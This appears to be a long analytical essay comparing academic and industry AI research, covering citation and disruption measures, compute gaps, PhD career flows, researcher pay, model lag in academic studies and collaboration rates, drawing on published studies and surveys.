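The evidence on disruption is contradictory. A disruptive paper is one that replaces what came before it, so that later researchers cite it and stop citing its predecessors. The usual index compares three groups of later papers:

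disruption = (papers citing only the new work − papers citing both it and its sources) ÷ (papers citing the new work, its sources or both)

The result ranges from −1 to 1. The Transformer should score high, because people who build on it have little reason to cite the older language networks it replaced.

Liang and colleagues found that industry papers were on average 42 per cent more disruptive than academic ones. Chow and Poon found that academic papers were more disruptive, with a 10.3 per cent chance of being in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 7.8 per cent for both industry and joint papers.

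Both results could be correct. Liang and colleagues compared averages, which a few extremely disruptive company papers can raise. Chow and Poon counted how many papers passed a threshold, so an extreme score counted no more than one just above the threshold. Liang and colleagues also used only conference papers, while Chow and Poon included journal articles and preprints.

The index can also give obscure work a high score. If four later papers cite a minor study and none cites its sources, the study scores 4 ÷ 4, or 1, the maximum. If 1,000 papers cite a famous study but not its sources, 500 cite both, and 8,500 cite only the sources, the famous study scores (1,000 − 500) ÷ 10,000, or 0.05. If Chow and Poon's most disruptive tenth contains many papers of the minor kind, academia's lead there means little. Chow and Poon warn that the index does not directly measure quality or novelty. Liang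 and colleagues' study is the more thorough of the two, but the evidence is too weak to show that either sector does more to redirect the field.

### What citation counts leave out

The most important omission is work that companies never publish. If a company discovers a better way to train a model and keeps it secret, the discovery can shape every product it sells without being cited. OpenAlex covers only published and indexed research, as Chow and Poon point out. Any count of papers therefore understates what companies know, by an amount outsiders can't measure.

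Some company research is public but appears in places that scholarly databases cover badly. Gnewuch and Ruas note that organisations such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral publish mostly through their own channels rather than at conferences. Company research can still make the most-cited lists. Stanford HAI's list for 2023 included OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, Meta's on Llama 2 and Google's on PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots. A report that exists only as a page on a company's website is more likely to be left out.

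Researchers who test GPT-4 normally cite its report to identify the model, whether or not they learned anything from the report. They cite popular datasets and software from universities in the same way. These citations show that researchers used the model, dataset or software, so the report on a heavily used model can become one of the most cited papers of the year even if it explains little about how the model works.

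Citations take time to accumulate, so the latest list could still change, but the lists look fairly stable so far. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the number of top-100 papers from the United States went from 59 to 58 for 2022 and stayed at 50 for 2023. Citation delay could explain industry's low numbers only if it affected company papers more than academic ones. Liang and colleagues' finding that academic papers do not catch up later gives no reason to expect that.

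Finally, "AI research" covers much more than research on frontier models. Stanford HAI labelled about 34,000 of the 258,000 papers from 2024, or 13 per cent, as being about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Machine learning and computer vision were the largest topics. An academic can be among the most cited people in AI for work on medical images or robot navigation and have no special knowledge of large language models. Academia's strong position in the top 100 is therefore good evidence that university research still matters to the field, but much weaker evidence about who understands the most capable systems.

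### Have companies stopped publishing their best work?

Papers from companies alone fell from 36 on the lists for 2021 and 2022 combined to 13 on those for 2023 and 2024. If each place on the list were an independent draw, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. Almost all of the fall came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 started a commercial race in language models.

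Stanford HAI's explanation is that, as competition has grown, many company laboratories now publish less often or reveal less in their papers. This fits the timing. Stanford HAI gives no figures to support it, but there is other relevant evidence.

The number of joint papers by companies and universities on the list fell from 35 in 2022 to 25 in 2023, which suggests that companies did not simply switch from publishing alone to publishing with universities. Google's total, which includes its joint papers, fell from 20 to eight over the same period. Some company work may have shifted into "other collaborations", which rose from 17 to 24, but even if companies contributed to all seven extra papers, that would not offset the drop of 22 in company-only and joint papers.

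There is less evidence of a general decline in company publishing. Gnewuch and Ruas report that the share of conference papers with industry funding dropped from 11 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2022, and suggest that large companies may increasingly be using their own channels. But that drop came too early to match a fall in industry's number of top-100 papers, which was still rising slightly in 2022. Stanford HAI's figures for all AI papers show industry's share rising from 7.1 per cent in 2023 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, although the increase may not be real because the comparison between those two years is doubtful.

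Companies could instead be publishing about as many papers as before but withholding those that would have been most influential. This would explain a sharp fall in their top-cited papers without a matching fall in their total. It would also fit the drop in companies' per-paper advantage from roughly 8:1 to 2:1, and the finding that individual researchers publish less after they move to companies.

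Academic work may also have become more competitive. University-only papers on the list rose from 27 in 2022 to 42 in 2023. The arrival of chatbots created a large audience for papers that explained, tested or surveyed the new models. Because the list has only 100 places, a surge of such papers would push company papers off it even if the companies had changed nothing.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to count what the same company laboratories published before and after 2022 and how often other researchers cited it. Liang and colleagues' data ends in 2020, Chow and Poon's in 2021, and Gnewuch and Ruas's in 2022, so all three datasets stop before the fall began.

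## How far behind are universities in computing power and staff?

In April 2024 a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing power. Few academics could put that many to use, and most company researchers don't get that many either, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which projects are compared. Industry also took a growing share of new AI PhDs until 2022, but universities have since regained some of it.

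### What an academic researcher can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for a single project. Most could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The survey spread through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so researchers unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to respond.

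The same number of GPUs can provide very different amounts of computing power. The RTX 3090, a desktop card, cost $1,300 and has a peak speed of 70 trillion operations a second. The A100, built for data centres, cost $19,000, is more than four times as fast and has over three times the memory. Only 10 per cent of respondents had access to H100s, the newest chips at the time. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. A Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national pool of 10,000 H100s.

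About 85 per cent of the academics surveyed had no budget for cloud computing, which is expensive for long-term use. Eight A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Those who relied on a shared cluster sometimes waited two or three days for a turn, and longer before conference deadlines. For 41 per cent, the cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which limits the size of the models they can train.

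More recent evidence is similar. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics. The typical project used between one and eight GPUs, and roughly half used four or fewer. Those numbers stayed steady from 2022 to 2024. Newer chips are faster, so academics' computing power probably grew somewhat, but far more slowly than the fivefold yearly growth at the frontier.

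Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train a range of published models from scratch on academic hardware. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. The team estimated that four A100 GPUs would take 41 days with default software settings but only 18 with well-chosen ones, or 72 GPU-days instead of the original 192. They extrapolated from the time taken by a few training steps, so the estimates leave out crashes, failed attempts and preliminary trial runs. Even so, the results suggest that some academics could train models they had assumed were out of reach.

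### University clusters and company fleets

Several American universities have built clusters much larger than a single research group could afford. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that Princeton bought 300 H100s for its larger AI projects. Stanford's Marlowe cluster has 248, according to Stanford HAI. Harvard Gazette's *Massive increase of computing power for Kempner Institute* describes a planned expansion to 1,144 GPUs at the Harvard institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence.

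Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the corresponding figures for five leading AI developers in December 2025. It converts their various chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| Who uses the chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Typical academic project | 4 GPUs |
| Stanford (Marlowe) | 248 H100s |
| Princeton | 300 H100s |
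| Harvard (Kempner Institute) | 1,144 GPUs |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 H100-equivalents |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 H100-equivalents |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 H100-equivalents |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 H100-equivalents |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 H100-equivalents |

The company figures are uncertain, particularly for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies also use their chips for other things. Estimates for OpenAI range from about 1.25 million to 2.2 million. No plausible error would change the comparison, because even the low estimate for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, is more than 480 times the number of GPUs at the Kempner Institute.

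Companies also need much of this hardware to serve their customers. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development. If that split still held in December, OpenAI's researchers had about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 3,500 times as many as Marlowe. Marlowe is not Stanford's only cluster, but NVIDIA's *Stanford’s DGX SuperPOD Marlowe Helps Researchers Scale AI and Data-Driven Discovery* reports that it has more than 500 active research accounts across all seven of the university's schools, or about half an H100 per account.

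The gap in computing power has been growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts growth in university computing at about 18 per cent a year, compared with 78 per cent in industry. At those rates, computing power would grow 2.3-fold in five years at a university and 18-fold at a company.

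The same survey lists the best university-owned supercomputers as peaking at 0.1 to 10 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). That looks far too low, since Marlowe's 248 H100s have a combined peak of around 250 petaflops. The difference is probably because supercomputing specialists usually count operations on long, very precise numbers, while AI researchers use shorter ones, which the chips process much faster. The growth rates are more useful here than the petaflop figures.

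### One month on eight H100s

To compare a university project with a frontier model, take a well-equipped academic team that has eight H100s to itself for 30 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of that speed. Thirty days is 2.6 million seconds, which gives:

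8 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is enough to train a model with around 8 billion parameters if the team follows the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Khandelwal and colleagues' benchmark is similar, with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that would take 32 days to train on eight H100s. The 40 per cent figure assumes that the team has tuned its software. With default settings, the Pythia models ran at about 17 per cent of the chips' peak speed, so training took about six times as long as it would have at peak.

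The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8 × 10²¹ ≈ 60,000

The academic team would need 5,000 years to match it. With all of Marlowe to itself, the team would need about 160 years. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could together have done the team's month of work in about 12 seconds.

Epoch AI allows for an error of up to a factor of 30 in its least certain estimates. If Grok 4's true figure were 30 times lower, the ratio would still be about 2,000.

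The ratio may well be higher for newer models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. About 300 megawatts would power 200,000 H100s, and running them for three months, again at 40 per cent of peak, would give 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 160,000 times the academic team's total. However, the estimate assumes training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A university team could do the same, which would bring the ratio down to about 80,000. Anthropic has not published the figure, so this is informed guesswork, and Grok 4 is the safer basis for comparison.

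Eight H100s for a month is also more than most academics get. Four A100s for a week, which is closer to what Khandelwal and colleagues found, supply about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is slightly more than OpenAI used in 2020 to train the smallest of its eight GPT-3 models. Training Grok 4 took about 1.7 million times as much computation as the four A100s supply in that week.

Even these ratios leave out much of what companies spend on research. Epoch AI points out that before the final training run, companies try ideas at different scales, generate artificial training data and build models they never release. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.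 A university that obtained enough compute for one frontier run would still need more for the experiments that show how to set it up. It could skip some of those experiments by copying published methods that had already worked for others.

### Why published papers show a much smaller gap

The gap looks very different in research papers. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. On average, teams with an industry author reported hardware about five times as powerful as purely academic teams did. Around 30 per cent of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, while others had about the same as a university group. The comparison covers only hardware speed, so a team that ran its machines for six months would look the same as one that ran them for a week.

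Hao and colleagues found even less difference. They identified 5,889 papers on foundation models accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and used a language model to extract hardware details. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and the number of GPUs was not strongly related to whether the senior author worked at a university or a company.

This is compatible with a 60,000-fold gap at the frontier because conference papers are rarely about frontier training runs. Only about 13 per cent of the foundation-model papers dealt mainly with training a model from scratch, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Nearly half dealt with running existing models, and about a third with adapting them after initial training. A Microsoft researcher testing whether a new prompting method improves a model's answers may need no more hardware than a professor running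 the same test.

The median also does not reflect the few very large projects. In Hao and colleagues' data the mean was 46 GPUs, more than ten times the median. If 99 papers each used four GPUs and one used 4,246, for example, the median would be four and the mean would be 46.

Many of the largest projects may be missing from the data. Only 16.5 per cent of the papers stated how many GPUs their authors had used. As a check, Hao and colleagues examined 312 papers whose authors had answered their survey. The authors could supply a GPU count for 288, two human readers found one in 172, and the language model found one in 116. Where both the authors' figure and the paper's were available, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated, often because they had left some experiments out.

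Counting GPUs can also miss computing power used by Google, which published more of these papers than any other organisation. Google makes its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and a project that ran entirely on TPUs would have no GPUs to count. When Hao and colleagues measured computing speed rather than GPU count, industry dominated the top of the range. They take this as a sign of a growing gap between companies and universities.

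A survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, supports the view that most ordinary projects do not depend on enormous computers. Academics spent less on compute than company researchers but reported using similar amounts of hardware, and both groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would stop them from contributing in future. Respondents were more likely to say that their choice of projects was limited by a shortage of skilled people than by a lack of compute, and they rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. However, academics were more likely than company researchers to report that their need for compute was growing faster than their access to it, and the heaviest users were the most worried about access.

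CSET's finding applies to AI researchers in general, few of whom are trying to build a frontier model. It means lack of compute does not shut most academics out of AI research. The 60,000-fold ratio is relevant to the much smaller group who want to test how the largest models acquire their abilities.

### Where new PhDs go

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) still gives 70 per cent as the current rate. More recent figures show that the trend has partly reversed.

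Stanford HAI uses a yearly survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. The table shows where new AI PhDs found work, leaving out the few who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 72% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

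The number of graduates entering academia nearly doubled in two years, to its highest level since the series began. The summary at the start of Stanford HAI's chapter is slightly wrong to describe industry's share as flat and all the growth as going to academia. In the data, the number entering industry hardly changed, while industry's share fell by 12 percentage points. Of the 80 extra graduates, 66 entered academia.

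Including graduates in other situations lowers the percentages slightly and allows a comparison with older reports. On that basis, industry's share was 44.4 per cent in 2010 and 65.7 per cent in 2019, according to the AI Index (2021). It was about 63 per cent in 2024. Academia's share fell from 42.1 to 23.7 per cent and then rose to about 32 per cent, regaining less than half of the loss.

Stanford HAI argues that the recent figures challenge the idea of an exodus from academia. The figures do show that the exodus was no longer accelerating in 2024. But industry still hired twice as many new AI PhDs as universities did, and two years of growth are too few to establish a lasting change. Some of the academic jobs may also be temporary research posts, whose holders could later move to companies.

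Computing departments are growing. In 2024–25, those in the United States and Canada had about 6,700 faculty members, nearly two-thirds of them on the tenure track. The Computing Research Association, which surveys these departments, projects about 7,500 two years later. These figures cover all of computing, so they do not show whether universities are gaining or losing people who know how to train large AI models.

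### How companies recruit researchers

Good research can lead people out of academia. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed the careers of about 150,000 people around the world who had published at computer science conferences. Among those with PhDs, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from 61 per cent in 2005 to 47 per cent in 2020, while the share at one of six big technology companies rose from 5 to 11 per cent. Each AI paper they published before graduating made them more likely to join one of those companies.

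People who publish AI papers may be more interested in industry jobs, so Miserocchi and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of publication. They used ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its referees' scores, even for rejected papers. When two papers have nearly identical scores, one may be accepted and the other rejected, partly by luck. The researchers took about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, and compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories.

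Having a paper accepted raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, a published paper helped men get jobs at the big companies and women get tenure-track jobs. The conferences that universities rely on to identify promising academics were therefore also helping companies to hire them, at least among young men.

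Higher pay is an obvious attraction of industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to confidential US Census Bureau employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2001, the top 1 per cent of earners made at least about $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. By 2021 these thresholds were $1.94 million and $392,000, and the gap between them had grown fivefold to about $1.5 million. The true gap is probably larger, because the data exclude gains on shares and unexercised stock options.

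The share of America's AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. "Industry" means any employer that is not a university or similar institution, so it includes hospitals. An "AI researcher" is anyone whose publications are mostly in AI or a related field, including somebody who wrote one paper as a student and then took an ordinary programming job. The 68 per cent is therefore not the share of leading AI scientists who worked for technology companies.

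The share of academic AI researchers leaving academia each year rose from 2.2 per cent at the start of the 2010s to 3.4 per cent in the early 2020s. Younger researchers were the most likely to leave. After Google published the Transformer in 2017, researchers under 40 increasingly moved to large, long-established firms, while their moves to other employers stayed level. About 70 per cent of those who left academia had not returned within five years. CSET found that most academics did not regard compute as a major reason to leave, so giving them more GPUs might not persuade many to stay.

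### What researchers publish after they leave

Researchers who moved permanently from academia to industry published about 65 per cent fewer papers a year than would otherwise be expected, and obtained 530 per cent more patents. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities, since changing jobs may itself reduce productivity for a while. The comparison covered the three years before and after the move. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand, which makes it more likely that the move to industry caused the change. However, some people may have chosen industry because they had already lost interest in publishing.

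The 530 per cent increase in patents means 6.3 times as many, but from a low base, since most academics have few or none. The chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing any paper fell by 30 points. Many former academics stopped appearing in the public record.

Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar decline using different data. Five years after moving to one of the six big companies, computer scientists were publishing 57 per cent less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. Their AI papers fell by 46 per cent and their other papers by 65 per cent. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year to such moves. That is few compared with the 258,000 AI papers of 2024, but unusually productive researchers would have published them at selective conferences. The estimate could be too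 high if researchers had published more than usual just before moving to impress employers.

After joining the big companies, people published fewer papers overall but a greater number of highly cited AI papers, so the fall in total output overstates the loss to science. This fits the earlier evidence that company papers attract more citations. But both studies cover moves from before the commercial race after ChatGPT made companies more secretive. People who have joined since may be publishing less of their best work.

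Universities lose practical knowledge as well as papers when someone who has trained a frontier model stops publishing. That person knows which problems arise at that scale and which published methods fail there. Academics can then learn this only from former colleagues in private, if at all.

### Rationing inside companies

Moving to an AI company does not guarantee researchers access to its computers. In the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, current and former employees describe competing for Google's chips in 2026 with paying cloud customers, the search business and the team behind Gemini, Google's main AI model.

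Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI laboratory, noticed in 2025 that Gemini could not tell from a photograph who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on the problem but concluded he would not get enough computing power at Google, so he left and founded the company Elorian. He also recalled that Google had paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 to free chips for a large training run, and that some people gave up their work as a result.

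Google still has a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company is training a large model. Dai said that researchers who want more computing power often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini. Google Brain, one of the two laboratories that Google merged in 2023, used to give each researcher credits to spend on chips, at prices that rose and fell with demand. Some researchers borrowed the credits of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

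Most of the named sources had left Google, several to found companies, and they have reason to present leaving as necessary. But Google's management does not dispute the shortage. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said the company was short of compute in the near term, and Google said it allocates chips to its most important priorities.

A Google researcher with an unfashionable idea may be unable to test it at scale, much like a professor, but the company can give that researcher thousands of chips if it changes its mind. When Anna Goldie was preparing to leave Google DeepMind to start a company, Google offered her more computing power to stay. She left anyway and, after raising $335 million from investors, obtained about as much computing power as Google had offered.

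## How has the gap changed what academics study?

Academics increasingly study models that companies have trained and released, instead of building their own large models. A university group that cannot afford to train a large language model can still download one, examine its parameters, adapt it to a new task or look for its faults. Whether this shift is a loss depends on which questions academics have given up and whether the models they study are recent enough to support conclusions about frontier models.

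### From building models to studying them

An early example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers across the field began comparing their own systems with it, and the study of how it works became known as "BERTology". Besiroglu and colleagues searched the papers of the NeurIPS conference for BERT and two of its close relatives. They counted only papers that adapted or investigated such a model, excluding those that merely used BERT as a comparison, and found 20 in 2019, 34 in 2020 and 65 in 2021. The conference was growing too, so BERT's share of all papers rose less steeply, from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. Research on a released model therefore grew quickly, but the count includes papers by company researchers, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from universities.

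Companies release models partly because outsiders test and improve them without pay, and because new recruits then already know the company's tools. A release also influences what outsiders work on. When Meta published OPT, a family of language models, its researchers wrote that releasing them could help the wider community make such models more robust and less biased.

Research on a closed model also depends on its owner keeping the model available, because the experiment can't be repeated once the model is retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found 399 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers in 2023 and 4,570 in 2025. Some of these mentions were of open-weight models, which stay available to anyone who has a copy.

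### Where academics lost ground

Besiroglu and colleagues looked beyond BERT and a single conference, at about 1.2 million publications on 25 large machine learning topics, from robotics to machine translation. For each topic, they compared the change in how often abstracts used words linked to heavy computing with the change in the share of papers written only by academics between 2012 and 2021. A 10 per cent rise in the use of these words was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in the academic-only share. The fall was larger in language research, at 2.43 per cent overall and 2.76 per cent for language modelling. The slope printed on their chart of the 25 topics implies a smaller average effect, of about 1.2 percentage points, so the direction of the relationship is better established than its size.

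Counting words is a weak way to measure computing. Besiroglu and colleagues drew their list from the abstracts of papers whose models took at least 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The list contains "GPU" and "trillion", but also "size", "days", "memory" and "costs", so an abstract about a method that saves memory and runs on a single cheap GPU would score highly. Many researchers who used a lot of compute would not mention it, since only about a sixth of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined included a GPU count anywhere. And because companies built most of the very large models, the list may partly reflect how company researchers write. Besiroglu and colleagues found the same general pattern with other reasonable lists, especially in language research, so a few badly chosen words are unlikely to have produced the result.

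Even a perfect measure of compute would not show what caused a fall in academics' share of publications. Machine translation is worth money, so companies may have hired people to work on it and bought them large computers without driving any academics away. Academics' share would then fall even though they were publishing as much as before, or more.

### How old are the models that scientists use?

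Academics who rely on released models also have to choose which ones to use. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined 522,248 papers, from every field of science, that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models. Many of these citations only mention a model in passing, so the team used a language model to classify each citation, based on the surrounding sentences, as a mention, use of the model unchanged, or further training of it. Counting every citation as use would have overstated adoption by 160 per cent over the most recent five years.

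They measured the lag in two ways, first by the model's age when the paper came out. For papers published from 2019 to 2024, that age averaged 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry, 4.7 in computer science and 6.0 in physics. The computer science average was slightly higher for papers since 2023, at 4.9 years.

The models scientists use have also become smaller relative to the ones developers build. In 2015 the average model scientists used had 5.4 times as many parameters as the average new model. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used. Nearly three-quarters of the models scientists used that year had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of new models had more.

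The size figure compares scientists' models with the average new foundation model, which is itself far smaller than frontier models, and the age figure includes the months or years it took to write and publish the paper. Neither figure therefore compares scientists' models with the best available. An old model may also be the right tool. AlphaFold 2 accounts for 56 per cent of the model use recorded in chemistry, and a newer chatbot would not help a chemist who needs a protein's shape. In computer science the most used model was ResNet-152, an image-recognition network.

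Trišović and colleagues offer some evidence that small models hold research back. Among papers since 2020 from the same field and year, those using a model ten times as large had 1.2 times as many citations. This correlation may not be causal, since well-funded groups probably both use larger models and attract more citations for other reasons. Researchers' preference for small models is consistent with a preference for models they can run themselves, since 78 per cent of the models in use had open weights. Use of closed models was growing much faster, though from a low base.

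### Are academic tests of AI out of date?

The lag matters more when a paper tests what AI can do than when a physicist sorts images with a six-year-old network and makes no claim about frontier AI. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the lag for 12,668 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other areas. They used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the strongest model in each paper with the best model publicly available when the tests took place.

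The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points a year. On the same scale, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is one major version older.

The size of the lag depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Fewer than a fifth of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place six months before publication. If the true delay was a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points, less than half the distance between the two Claude models. So researchers tend to test models that are behind the frontier, but "a generation behind" may overstate the lag.

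Overly general conclusions can do more damage than the lag itself. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general, although every paper had tested particular models with particular settings. The claim that "AI cannot read heart traces" may be false by the time it is published, even if the underlying finding, that one 2023 model misreads them, is still true. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a smaller audit of 40 publications, makes the same distinction and recommends updating only the claims that depend on the frontier.

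Nobody reran the experiments on newer models, so the audit does not show how many conclusions would change. Papers with negative conclusions were no further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, so the audit also does not support the suspicion that sceptics get their results by testing weak models.

Medicine has the clearest record of the lag over time. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the newest model named in a study was on average four months old at publication in early 2023 and 18 months old by mid-2026. Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, were among the furthest behind. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review).

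Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials. Among studies of models that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than other work, but 62 per cent of trials had tested a discontinued model. However, slow research can look like a poor choice of model in these data, because a team that chose GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, when it was new and published two years later would also be counted as having tested a discontinued model. The comparison also rests on only 22 trials of models still being updated.

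Lack of training compute probably explains little of this lag. Anyone with an API account can test a company's newest public model without owning a GPU, though the fees for a large study can be high. Gringras and Salahshoor mention cost, access and publication delays as possible causes, but do not try to separate their effects.

### Do academics and companies work together?

Joint projects with companies could give academics access to newer models and larger computers. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) looked for such projects among about 127,000 AI papers posted between 2021 and 2025 on arXiv, the main preprint archive in computer science. The number of papers with both academic and company authors nearly tripled, from 2,528 to 7,441 a year. But the archive grew just as fast, and research teams grew larger, which by itself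 makes a mixed team more likely.

Their index corrects for both by comparing the actual share of mixed papers with the share that would result if authors teamed up at random. If every author is either an academic or a company researcher, then for a paper with *k* authors:

chance of a mixed team = 1 − (academics' share of authors)ᵏ − (companies' share of authors)ᵏ

The index is the observed share of mixed papers divided by the average of these probabilities. A value of 1 means academics and company researchers work together as often as would be expected by chance.

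Maganur and Kejriwal's counts imply that about 72 per cent of authors were academics and 28 per cent worked for companies. If teams of five were drawn at random from these authors, about 80 per cent would include both groups. About 19 per cent of the papers did, which is 0.24 times the rate expected by chance. The published monthly values of this ratio, which use the actual team sizes, mostly lie between 0.23 and 0.37.

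However, random mixing is a very demanding standard. People write papers with their students and colleagues at their own institution, so researchers from any two institutions would fall well short of it. A low score therefore does not show that the compute divide keeps academics and companies apart. The trend is more informative. Maganur and Kejriwal describe a deepening institutional divide, but their index stayed roughly flat, which gives little support for the claim that the divide is deepening.

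The team also could not classify authors for 32 per cent of the papers from 2021 or 37 per cent of those from 2025. They checked 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand, and between about 12 and 30 per cent were mixed, depending on the year. Reassigning the remaining unclassified papers in each year's proportions raised the index to between 0.33 and 0.47. The team also assumed that half of each mixed paper's authors worked for companies. If the true figure were a fifth, a random team of five would be mixed only about 63 per cent of the time, and the index in the example would rise from 0.24 to 0.30. The figure for December 2025 is close to zero only because the data for that month were incomplete.

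Companies do not appear to have crowded academics out of the archive. In the same counts, academic-only papers outnumbered company-only papers by about seven to one in both 2021 and 2025.

### What do researchers say limits them?

The strongest evidence against a general compute shortage comes from a CSET survey of AI researchers, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The team collected email addresses for about 27,000 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and nearly 3,900 more who worked on AI in industry. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, mostly in June 2022. Of those who finished the survey, 274 worked in universities and 120 in companies. If the team emailed everyone on its list, fewer than 2 per cent replied. The academics came from a wide range of universities, but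 people with strong views about computing may have been more likely to answer.

Ninety per cent of respondents said specialised knowledge or skill was very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute and 51 per cent of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 per cent would hire people first, and about a fifth would buy compute first.

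In the two years before the survey, 76 per cent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. But 43 per cent had never rejected a project for that reason. The survey also found that academics and company researchers use similar amounts of hardware, but it measured use in GPU-hours, and an old desktop card does much less computation in an hour than the newest chip.

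In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said that academics with little compute worried less than outsiders expected because they had already settled into topics that do not need much. One respondent described choosing such projects deliberately, and wrote that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". This makes the low level of concern harder to interpret, because someone who gave up on training large models years ago no longer considers projects they would have to reject for lack of compute.

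The survey also predates ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs grow fivefold each year, which would have made them more than 600 times as large over the following four years. Only 40 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that compute would drive progress over the next decade, compared with 59 per cent for the previous one. They might answer differently today. More AI researchers now work on large language models, which could make the shortage feel worse, but they can also do a great deal with released models and APIs that hardly existed in 2022. The exact percentages are out of date, but the explanation that people adapt to the equipment they have should still hold.

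### Pushed out, or specialising?

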